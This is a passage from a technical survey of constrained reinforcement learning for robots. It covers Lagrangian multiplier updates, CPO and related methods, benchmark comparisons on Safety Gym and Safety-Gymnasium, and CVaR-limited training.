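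A large K_I also removed the swings but reduced the reward. In DoggoButton1, K_I = 0.1 kept the cost near the limit, but λ jumped between extremes and the return was lower. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. They called the results a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but they used limits of 50 to 200 outside PointGoal1, so most of their scores are not comparable with those for d = 25.

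Stooke and colleagues also found that the right gains depend on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the Lagrange multiplier it requires 10 times as large, so the old gains are effectively 10 times too small. To correct this, they rescaled the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. In PointGoal1, training then looked nearly the same for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

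Researchers disagree about how much PID control helps. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports that it markedly reduced the largest violations in four tasks, with five seeds each. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that in practice it often fails to beat the plain update and adds settings to tune. Both can be true, because gains that work on one task may not help as much on another. Stooke and colleagues showed that a well-chosen proportional term makes K_I easier to choose, but they set the gains by hand.

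A large integral term can also be a problem. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the term grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a running average of the excess cost. But if the cost settles at the limit, this average decays to zero and the penalty disappears, so keeping λ positive requires the cost to stay somewhat above the limit.

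### ADRC multipliers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed another controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It differs from a PID multiplier in two ways. The first is a moving target. Instead of demanding the limit d at once, the controller follows a curve that starts at the current cost and eases down to d. If the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, the target after t updates is

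> 25 + 35(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

With c = 0.1, the target is 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. It allows early violations so that λ doesn't build up while the policy is still far from safe.

The other difference is an observer, which keeps a running estimate of the combined effect on the cost of everything besides λ. The controller is designed to cancel this effect. The observer's gain adapts during training to how abruptly the measured cost changes. Once the target has reached d, the update has the same three terms as a PID multiplier, so ADRC can be seen as PID control with a gentler start and partly adaptive gains.

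Zhang and colleagues compared the three multipliers in OmniSafe, applying each to PPO and three other algorithms. The table gives the PPO results. The violation rate is the proportion of constraint violations during training, so it covers all the policies, not only the final one.

| Task | Measure | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | Violation rate | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush | Average cost | 43.4 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
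| RacecarGoal | Violation rate | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal | Average cost | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate and average cost with all four algorithms in both tasks. But the results varied widely. In RacecarGoal, the PPO violation rates had spreads of 19 to 25 percentage points. If these are standard deviations over five seeds, the 25-point difference between PID and ADRC has a standard error of about 15 points.

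The paper mainly claims that ADRC reduces violation rates by up to 74 percent, the size of violations by 89 percent and average costs by 67 percent. These figures match the best result in a RacecarGoal test that tried three ADRC gains but only one PID setting. One ADRC setting had a violation rate of 20 percent, and PID had 79 percent. In the main comparison above, the reduction from PID to ADRC in the same task is 35 percent. The baselines also vary between experiments. TRPO with a plain multiplier has a violation rate of 64 percent in RacecarGoal in one table and 87 percent in another.

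With PPO in RacecarGoal, the full method had a violation rate of 33 percent. Removing the moving target raised it to 65 percent, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54 percent. Both parts seem to matter, but a moving target could be added to a PID multiplier just as easily, and that combination would be a useful baseline.

### PPO-EAL

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, added a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, which makes it an augmented Lagrangian:

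> J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (β/2)·max(0, J_c − d)²

The policy then responds as if the multiplier were λ + β·max(0, J_c − d). The second part responds immediately when J_c exceeds d, much like a proportional term, while λ adjusts more slowly. Unlike a squared penalty alone, the combination can meet the limit with a finite β, because λ still penalizes cost when J_c = d. Ding and colleagues prove this for a sufficiently large β, under standard assumptions and for policies near a solution.

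A second version, PPO-EAL-m, adds what they call momentum to the multiplier update:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d) + k(J_c − previous J_c))

Despite the name, this behaves like the proportional term in a PID multiplier. Over many updates, the changes in cost sum to the current cost minus the first one, so the extra term contributes k times that difference unless λ reaches zero.

They tested both versions in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs on GPUs, and not on Safety Gym. The hardest simulated task was a four-legged robot with separate limits on how often its joints could bend too far, move too fast or use too much torque:

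| Method | Position (limit 1%) | Speed (limit 0.1%) | Torque (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-Lagrangian also met all three limits, with a reward only 2 percent below the best. The PPO-EAL rows also match one seed from a separate five-seed test. In that test, PPO-EAL exceeded the torque limit on average, at 0.0084 percent. PPO-EAL-m met all three limits on average, but two of its five runs clearly failed. The theory calls for a large β, but the method worked when β was 1 to 20 times the multiplier's step size and failed at 50 and 100 times.

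Ding and colleagues also trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then tested the trained policy on real hardware. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 percent of 20 attempts and PPO in 30 percent. In successful attempts, the average peak contact force was 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with PPO-EAL-m. These results are good evidence for training with a force limit, but they provide little evidence about the new multiplier because the hardware test did not include PPO-Lagrangian.

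### Standard settings

Most papers on Safety Gym start from Ray and colleagues' settings. Those of Stooke and colleagues show how much a well-known baseline can differ:

| Setting | Ray and colleagues | Stooke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit d | 25 | 25 to 200, depending on the task |
| Steps per batch | 30,000 for Point and Car, 60,000 for Doggo | 13,312 |
| Training steps | 10 million for Point and Car, 100 million for Doggo | 40 million in one DoggoButton1 comparison |
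| Network | Two layers of 256 units, tanh activation | Layers of 512 units, tanh activation, plus a memory layer |
| Policy and critics | Separate networks | Shared parameters |
| Runs | 3 seeds | 4 per setting in the test of K_I |

Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not show each one's best performance. They also list no step size for λ, the setting that PPO-Lagrangian is most sensitive to. Values from other papers may not transfer directly. For example, Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10, so their gains may be too strong or too weak in a program that scales costs differently. Ji and colleagues note that a low starting value of λ delays the search for safe policies.

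### Signs of a badly tuned baseline

Plotting λ, the average cost and the return against training steps exposes most problems:

| What the plot shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| λ is still climbing at the end and the cost is above the limit | Step size too small, or too little training |
| Cost and λ rise and fall in turn, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind | Too little damping; try a proportional term |
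| λ jumps between almost zero and very high values | Step size or proportional gain too large |
| Cost is near zero for a long time and the return is low | λ rose too far early on, or started too high |
| λ stays at zero and the cost is below the limit | The limit has no effect, or the agent has not learned the task |

The first problem is easy to miss because the curves look smooth. With η = 0.0001 and an average cost of 55, λ grows by 0.003 per update and takes all 333 updates of a standard run to reach 1. If the task requires λ = 1, the baseline fails because the run ends before it can train with the right penalty.

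Two further checks don't need the multiplier's curve. First, with λ fixed at zero, PPO-Lagrangian should match unconstrained PPO apart from random variation. If it doesn't, the code differs in something besides the constraint. Second, no constrained method should earn much more reward than PPO, because every policy that meets the limit is also available to PPO. In Ding and colleagues' simulated arm-reaching task, PPO earned 18.5 and PPO-Lagrangian 18.7, while PPO-EAL earned 35.4 despite having limits that PPO didn't. The gap means PPO was far from the best policy, so it is a poor reference for that task. PPO-Lagrangian probably had the same trouble learning it.

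## Other methods that limit average cost, and how they rank

PPO-Lagrangian raises its cost weight only after it has measured too much cost. Before each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts how a change in the policy will affect return and cost, then picks the best change whose predicted cost meets the limit. PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O are later attempts to do this with less computation or more reliably. In tests, the simpler Lagrangian methods have usually kept closer to the limit than CPO, but have often given up much of the reward.

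### How CPO chooses an update

CPO extends TRPO, PPO's predecessor. CPO and TRPO both limit each update to a trust region around the current policy, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero for identical action distributions and grows as they move apart. For a single motor whose torque follows a normal distribution with a fixed spread, it equals half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. A trust region of size δ = 0.01 therefore limits the typical shift to 0.14 standard deviations per update.

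CPO has to predict the cost of policies that it has never run. It uses

> predicted cost = J_c + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where J_c is the discounted cost of the current policy, A_c is the cost advantage, the states s come from the current policy and the actions a come from the new one. The prediction for the return has the same form. As Tangri and Calliess note, these predictions match the true return and cost at the current policy, and so do their slopes, so they are accurate for small changes. For larger changes they are less reliable, because they assume that the robot keeps visiting the same states. A robot that starts turning left more often may reach hazards that barely appear in the old data.

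Achiam and colleagues simplify the problem further by treating return and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. If x is the change in the weights, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, each update solves

> maximise g·x, subject to J_c + b·x ≤ d and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution is x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ, where λ is the weight on cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian, and μ scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO computes both from scratch at every update.

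For example, suppose a policy has only two weights, the return gradient is g = (3, 4), the cost gradient is b = (5, 0), the cost limit is 25 and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Increasing either weight raises the return, but only the first also raises the cost.

| Current cost | Step x | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return | Cost weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.6, 0.8) | 23 | +5.0 | 0 |
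| 23 | (0.4, 0.92) | 25 | +4.9 | 0.25 |
| 28 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 25 | +1.4 | 1.2 |
| 31 | (−1, 0) | 26 | −3.0 | recovery step |

At a cost of 20, the limit has no effect and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 23, that step would bring the cost to 26, so CPO moves the first weight less and the second one more. At 28, it lowers the first weight, yet the return still rises. At 31, no step inside the circle can bring the cost down to 25, so CPO ignores the reward and moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

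> x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

After either kind of step, CPO checks the result on the sampled data without the linear approximation. If the new policy fails the check, CPO shortens the step and tries again.

CPO needs more computation than PPO because of the matrix H. A policy network with 60 inputs, two layers of 256 units and two outputs has about 82,000 weights, so H has about 6.7 billion entries. CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which uses only products of H with vectors, so it never has to write out the whole matrix.

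### What CPO's worst-case bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

> J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·m / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The guarantee is weak for typical settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by up to 1,400m. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost can't be higher than 100 anyway, so for a discounted limit of 2.5, the bound is informative only if m is below 0.07.

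The bound also applies only when a safe update exists and CPO solves the problem exactly, without the linear approximation or sampling errors. Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update with a safety margin that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. Under that update, if the first policy met the limit, every later one would too. But when the discount factor is close to 1, the margin grows so quickly that the steps might be tiny, so CPO uses the trust region without the margin.

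Sampling adds further error. A policy with a true average cost of 30 can appear to meet a limit of 25 in a batch of 30 episodes, and the gradients g and b are noisy too. Ji and colleagues add that CPO's approximations and its use of the inverse of H can occasionally produce bad updates.

Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and added a safety factor called cost shaping. A separate model learns to predict the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The robot then incurs a cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for being in one.

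### PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes the full TRPO step for reward, then moves to the nearest point where the predicted cost meets the limit. In the two-weight example with a cost of 23, PCPO goes to (0.6, 0.8) and then back to (0.4, 0.8), which adds 4.4 to the return, compared with 4.9 for CPO. With a cost of 31, it ends at (−1.2, 0.8), where the predicted cost is exactly 25. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but this point is 1.44 from the start, well outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable.

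First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS) begins by ignoring the network. It works out the best action probabilities inside the trust region, as if the program could set them freely in every state:

> best π(a|s) ∝ current π(a|s) · exp((A_r − λA_c) / μ)

In the earlier example of a left turn with a reward advantage of +3 and a cost advantage of +5, setting λ = 1 and μ = 2 multiplies the turn's probability by e⁻¹, or 0.37, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate these probabilities, using only ordinary gradient steps and no matrix H.

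Constrained update projection (CUP), like PCPO, takes a reward step and then corrects for cost. CUP does both with ordinary gradient steps, so it doesn't need PCPO's linear and quadratic approximations, and its correction can follow the curved boundary between safe and unsafe policies more closely.

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) drops the separate correction and maximises a single quantity:

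> predicted return − w · max(0, predicted cost − d)

P3O's penalty is zero below the limit and grows by w for each unit of cost above it. If an extra unit of cost adds k units of return, exceeding the limit gives no net benefit when w is greater than k, whereas with a squared penalty a small excess would still be beneficial. The disadvantage of P3O is that the slope of its penalty jumps from 0 to w at the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this makes training unstable near the limit.

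### The 2017 result and its reversal in 2019

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with their own implementation of a Lagrangian method. They gave both methods equivalent trust regions, so the main difference was how each chose the weight on cost. A point robot, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid learned the Circle task, and the point robot and ant also learned Gather. Each result combined 5 or 10 seeds.

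CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but corrected too much or too little before then. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then rose sharply because the multiplier increased too slowly. In the point robot's tasks, a starting multiplier of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the return substantially.

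Most of these results use the shaped cost, which is never lower than the true cost. A spike in the shaped cost above the limit is therefore not always a true violation, and the plots may make the Lagrangian method look less safe than it was.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result on Safety Gym. They ran all five algorithms themselves in 18 environments, with three seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The scores are relative to unconstrained PPO:

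| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept most of PPO's return but also 59 percent of its excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods because meeting the limit comes first. CPO's violation score was about 0.36 with the Point and Car robots and 1.065 with Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising. Achiam was an author of both the CPO and Safety Gym papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain it.

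They concluded that approximation errors kept CPO above the limit and that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out cost shaping, and this probably made CPO less safe. But in the 2017 experiments CPO nearly met the true limit even without shaping, so the omission is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

How the two kinds of method respond to a repeated error may matter more. Suppose that every update leaves the cost 10 higher than predicted. CPO aims for 25 and reaches 35, then does the same at the next update because it doesn't adjust for the earlier error. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier for as long as the measured cost is above 25, whatever the cause. The slow, cumulative multiplier that causes overshoot also corrects persistent errors. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the large gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian,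 which both build on TRPO.

### What PPO-Lagrangian's zero on Doggo means

With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero and a violation score of only 0.021. The low violation score doesn't mean it nearly solved these environments, because the robot made no useful progress towards its goals, and a robot that doesn't travel rarely enters a hazard. TRPO-Lagrangian did little better, with a return of 0.054.

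These zeros also lower PPO-Lagrangian's overall mean return, which was 0.24 across all environments but 0.36 across the 12 Point and Car environments. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean return was 0.33 overall and 0.47 across those 12. Neither average describes a typical environment, so reporting each robot separately is more informative.

One possible cause is the order in which the robot learns. Doggo has to learn to walk before it can earn much reward, but even clumsy movement can take it into a hazard. If the multiplier rises before Doggo has learned to earn reward by walking, the penalty discourages it from moving. Ji and colleagues' later results show that a constrained Doggo can walk. In DoggoCircle1, where the boundaries never move, PPO-Lagrangian earned 77 percent of PPO's return at less than half the cost limit, but in DoggoGoal1 it earned only 5 percent of PPO's return.

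### The 2023 Safety-Gymnasium results

Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium, using their own algorithm library, SafePO, and a cost limit of 25 for all of them. On the six velocity tasks, they reported that PPO-Lagrangian had 98 percent less cost than PPO and 45 percent less reward. The 98 percent reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because PPO's average cost on these tasks was about 30 times the limit. Any method that exactly met the limit on average would have cut the cost by 97 percent.

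The table below summarises their results for the velocity tasks and for 20 level 1 navigation tasks. A task counts as within the limit if the method's average cost is at most 25. A method has the best return in a task if its return is the highest among the methods within the limit. Returns are relative to PPO, and the median reduces the influence of PointPush1, where PPO's return was almost zero.

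| Method | Navigation: within limit (of 20) | Navigation: best return | Navigation: median return | Velocity: within limit (of 6) | Velocity: mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.55 |
| CUP | 11 | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.57 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 | 2 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.61 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.45 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.57 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.54 |
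| RCPO | 7 | 4 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.53 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 |

The navigation tasks have no consistent winner. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, but TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, another Lagrangian method, had the best return in as many tasks. In RacecarButton1, no method met the limit. These counts are a rough guide because each result comes from only ten evaluation rounds. Several costs are within 10 percent of the limit, so repeating the test could easily change which methods meet it.

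On the velocity tasks, which are relatively easy, most methods earned similar returns. Four results exceeded the cost limit, despite the paper's claim that none did. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the limit on Humanoid and 1.01 times on HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, FOCOPS's cost was 1.30 times the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's was 1.11 times. Only the Humanoid violation was large.

CPO did better here than in 2019. It met every velocity limit and as many navigation limits as TRPO-Lagrangian. In PointGoal1, its cost exceeded the limit by only 10 percent, and it kept 78 percent of PPO's return. Ji and colleagues found that its cost fluctuated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian's, which spent more time far above and far below the limit. PCPO tended to have lower costs and returns than CPO.

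The Lagrangian approach looks stronger again when several agents control parts of the same robot. Ji and colleagues published results for seven such velocity tasks. Multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in all seven, while multi-agent CPO exceeded it in four, by up to 30 percent.

### GUARD's comparison of method families

Comparisons often mix the effects of how a method handles cost and how it learns from reward, because a method built on PPO differs from CPO in both. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *GUARD* by building every method on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. They ran all the methods themselves, on robots ranging from a point to arms, legged robots and a drone. *GUARD* did not include PPO-Lagrangian, so TRPO-Lagrangian is the closest substitute.

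Lagrangian methods were the safest family overall but lost a lot of reward with complex robots. CPO and PCPO kept returns close to unconstrained TRPO but were less safe with those robots. This agrees with the 2019 results. PCPO's projection made the drone much safer, but with other robots it often slightly increased the cost, and with a six-jointed arm it lowered the return without improving safety.

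GUARD also includes methods that add a safety layer, which replaces each action the policy picks with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues say these methods have lower costs than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods, but they rank them last for safety when comparing the families. Differences between robots may explain the contradiction, since their detailed results show that the safety layer worked well with a drone and a three-jointed arm but failed with the ant, whose movements are harder to predict.

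GUARD set the cost limit d to zero, which affects the ranking. The multiplier can then only rise, because the measured cost is never below the limit. Lagrangian methods therefore penalise cost more heavily as training goes on, which helps to explain both their safety and their low returns. With a limit of 25, the multiplier can also fall, and the trade-off between safety and return may differ. No CPO, PCPO or Lagrangian method reliably reached zero cost in GUARD.

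### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hazra and colleagues introduced incrementally penalized PPO (IP3O), which smooths the sudden change in P3O's penalty. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is w times

> x, if x ≥ 0
>
> α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x < 0

Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at wα, so the robot gains little by becoming ever more cautious. At the limit, the two parts of the curve have the same slope.

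This gives the robot a safety margin. If an extra unit of cost adds k units of return, the best policy's cost is α·ln(w/k) below the limit. With w = 2k and α = 0.5, the margin is 0.35 units of cost. Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the original constrained problem for any w at least as large as the required multiplier. Because of the margin, this is only approximately true unless w equals that multiplier. A small margin is harmless and may be useful when cost estimates are noisy.

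The IP3O paper compares its method with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version, CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O and IPO, which uses a logarithmic penalty. All the baseline results come from the paper's own runs, which used code adapted from the OmniSafe library and a limit of 25. On the velocity tasks, the paper reports that IP3O met the limit with higher returns than the other compliant methods. FOCOPS and PCPO had higher returns than IP3O with Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, IP3O had the lowest violations overall but slightly less reward.

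The results on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks are less clear. Hazra and colleagues write that IP3O consistently kept to the limit better than the baselines, but also that its policy often violated the limit in exchange for much higher rewards. Their summary of violations supports the second statement, since IP3O did slightly worse on it than the best baseline.

They also chose a different α for each suite: 0.5 for velocity, 0.1 for navigation and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but caused frequent violations. The comparison is fair only if they tuned the baselines for each suite to a similar extent.

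Their claim that the earlier methods IPO and P3O add a penalty only after a violation is also inaccurate. This is true of P3O, but IPO adds log(d − J_c)/t to the objective, where t is a positive constant. That term falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit from below, so IPO discourages a violation before it happens. IPO's weakness is that the logarithm is undefined once the cost is above the limit, so it needs a safe policy to start from or a separate rule for recovery.

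The new methods also did better in the 2026 tests of ADRC multipliers and PPO-EAL described earlier. In both papers, the method's inventors ran the baselines themselves.

All of these methods learn only from recent data. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them, so they can often learn a task with fewer steps and possibly fewer accidents. Ray and colleagues considered methods with memory, or with a model of the environment, especially promising for this reason. However, the stored costs come from older policies, so an off-policy Lagrangian method still needs fresh episodes, or a correction for the age of its data, to judge whether the current policy meets the limit. A fair comparison with PPO-Lagrangian should show results at several training lengths, because after one million steps the off-policy method may have almost finished learning while PPO-Lagrangian is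 only a tenth of the way through a standard run.

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use a model of the environment. Before the robot starts to explore, several neural networks learn from recorded data how actions change the state. During training, the program uses them to make the smallest correction to each action that satisfies a safety rule:

> h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

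The function h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If h is the distance to a hazard and α is 0.2, a robot 0.5 units away must be at least 0.4 units away after the next step. As long as the model is accurate, the robot can approach the hazard ever more slowly but never enter it. To allow for errors, the program uses a more pessimistic prediction where the model is uncertain. If no action satisfies the rule, the program allows a small violation and penalises it heavily.

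Narava and colleagues report returns similar to those of existing methods with significantly fewer violations. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, their method has the advantage of recorded data and the function h, which indicates where the danger lies. Collecting the data may also have involved unsafe steps that the training cost doesn't include. The result supports using such information where it is available, but it doesn't show that the method would rank higher without it.

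The recent results therefore don't support a single ranking. PPO-Lagrangian is still the most useful reference because it met the most navigation limits in the 2023 test and appears in most later comparisons. A version with a PID or ADRC multiplier is the natural second baseline, since a new method should beat a well-damped multiplier as well as the plain one. TRPO-Lagrangian is a useful addition for navigation tasks because it earned much more reward there than PPO-Lagrangian in both 2019 and 2023. CPO is most useful for testing a new trust-region method, but a lower cost than CPO's is weak evidence of safety.

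## Training with a limit on conditional value-at-risk

To rule out policies whose episodes are mostly safe but occasionally disastrous, a designer can limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes:

> maximise J_r, subject to CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d

With a limit on conditional value-at-risk, training depends on rare episodes, and a PPO batch may not contain any. Methods differ mainly in how they handle this shortage.

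### Three updates instead of two

Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extended the Lagrangian approach to limits on CVaR and on violation probability. For CVaR they used the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the minimum of η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε over a cost level η. Putting this expression in place of the average cost gives

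> maximise over policies and η, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_r − λ(η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε − d)

The search for η is now part of the overall maximisation instead of the constraint. Lee and colleagues give a short proof, adapted from Chow and colleagues, that the two problems are equivalent. If a policy meets the CVaR limit, setting η to the policy's VaR satisfies the constraint. Conversely, the expression is never below CVaR, so if any η satisfies the constraint, the policy meets the limit.

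After each batch, the program makes three updates:

1. **VaR estimate.** The slope of the expression in η is 1 − P(C > η)/ε. The program therefore raises η if more than a share ε of episodes exceed it, and lowers η if fewer do.
2. **Policy.** Each episode with return R gets the score R − (λ/ε)(C − η)⁺. The update makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely.
3. **Multiplier.** λ changes as in PPO-Lagrangian, but the estimate of η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε takes the place of the average cost.

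Suppose ε = 0.10, d = 50, λ = 0.5 and η = 40, and 3 of 20 episodes have costs above 40, at 50, 70 and 100. The share above η is 0.15, which exceeds ε, so η rises. The excesses of 10, 30 and 60 average 5 over the whole batch, so the CVaR estimate is 40 + 5/0.10 = 90. This exceeds d, so λ rises too. The policy update subtracts 50, 150 and 300 points from the three episodes and nothing from the other 17. The CVaR estimate is higher than 85, the average cost of the worst two episodes, because η has not yet reached the level that minimises the expression.

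Chow and colleagues update η fastest and λ slowest, and prove that the method then converges to a locally optimal policy. They tested it on an optimal stopping problem and an online marketing problem, not on robots. Tangri and Calliess object that the method gives no guarantee about constraint violations during training.

### Keeping track of the cost so far

The score above applies to a whole episode, so it doesn't show which steps contributed to it. It can be split into step costs by giving the first η unsafe steps a cost of zero and each later unsafe step a cost of 1/ε. With η = 40 and ε = 0.10, the 41st unsafe step has a cost of 10. These step costs add up to (C − η)⁺/ε, and an ordinary cost critic can learn to predict them.

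However, the penalty for entering a hazard now depends on how many unsafe steps the robot has already taken. A robot with 10 unsafe steps gets no penalty, while one with 45 gets a penalty of 10 per step, even if both are in the same place. The policy and the critic therefore need the running total as an extra input. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) traces this idea to a 2011 paper by Xu and Mannor and credits Chow and colleagues with extending it to CVaR.

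### CVaR-PPO limits low returns

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying et al., 2022) combines this kind of constraint with PPO. Despite the title, the tail consists of the episodes with the lowest return, not those with the highest safety cost, and the constraint requires their average return to stay above a threshold.

The program collects a PPO batch and estimates advantages as usual. It then compares each episode's return R with η, the return that a share ε of episodes falls below. If R is lower than η, the program subtracts a penalty of (λ/ε)(η − R) from the advantages in that episode. It then runs the clipped PPO update and also adjusts η and λ. With ε = 0.10, λ = 0.02 and η = 2,000, an episode that returns 1,400 gets a penalty of 120. The penalty discourages every action in the episode, including sensible ones.

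Ying and colleagues wanted policies that keep working when something disturbs the robot. They proved that the loss of return under a disturbance depends on the gap in value between the best and worst states, and their method, CVaR-PPO, uses CVaR to control this risk. In MuJoCo tasks, they disturbed either the policy's observations or the robot's movement. CVaR-PPO earned more reward than the comparison methods and was more robust to both disturbances. The tests didn't count unsafe events, so they don't show whether CVaR-PPO stays within a cost limit. To use it for safety costs, a programmer has to replace R with −C in the constraint, which gives the penalty used by Chow and colleagues.

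### Thirty episodes per batch

The usual PPO batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. At ε = 0.02, a batch contains 0.6 tail episodes on average, and 55 percent of batches contain none. At ε = 0.05, the average is 1.5, and 21 percent of batches contain none.

Suppose 98 percent of a policy's episodes cost 30 and the other 2 percent cost 90. At ε = 0.02, the VaR is 30 and the CVaR is 90. Even if the program already has the right η of 30, its CVaR estimate depends heavily on luck:

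| Episodes costing 90 in the batch | Probability | CVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 30 |
| 1 | 33% | 130 |
| 2 | 10% | 230 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 330 or more |

The estimates average 90, the correct value, but no single batch gives it. Under a limit of 60, most batches would lower λ and the rest would raise it sharply. Sorting the episodes in each batch by cost doesn't solve the problem, because the tail contains only 0.6 of an episode and the estimate is therefore the highest cost in the batch. That cost averages about 57, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

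Updating the multiplier slowly can average out much of this noise over many batches. The policy update is harder to fix, because more than half of the batches contain no costly episodes and so give no information about what leads to one. The others contain one or two, whose excess cost the formula multiplies by 1/ε = 50. PPO's clipping probably makes this worse, because it may give a rare costly episode less influence than the factor of 50 is meant to give it.

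Larger batches help, but they require either fewer policy updates or a longer run. A batch needs 500 episodes, or 500,000 steps, to contain an average of ten tail episodes at ε = 0.02. A run of 10 million steps would then have 20 policy updates instead of 333. Keeping 333 updates would take 167 million steps.

A larger tail share also helps, but it weakens the guarantee. At ε = 0.30, a batch of 30 episodes has nine in the tail. If costs are never negative, a policy with a CVaR of 25 at ε = 0.30 can still have a CVaR as high as 0.30 × 25/0.02 = 375 at ε = 0.02. The program can also pool several recent batches to estimate η and CVaR, but the older episodes come from earlier policies.

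### Learning the tail with a critic

A critic can learn about the tail from every step, including those in ordinary episodes. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a critic to predict the mean and variance of the remaining cost. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

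If G is the discounted cost from the current step onwards, c the current cost and G′ the discounted cost from the next step onwards, then G = c + γG′. This gives two rules for learning from one step at a time:

> E[G] = c + γE[G′]
>
> E[G²] = c² + 2γcE[G′] + γ²E[G′²]

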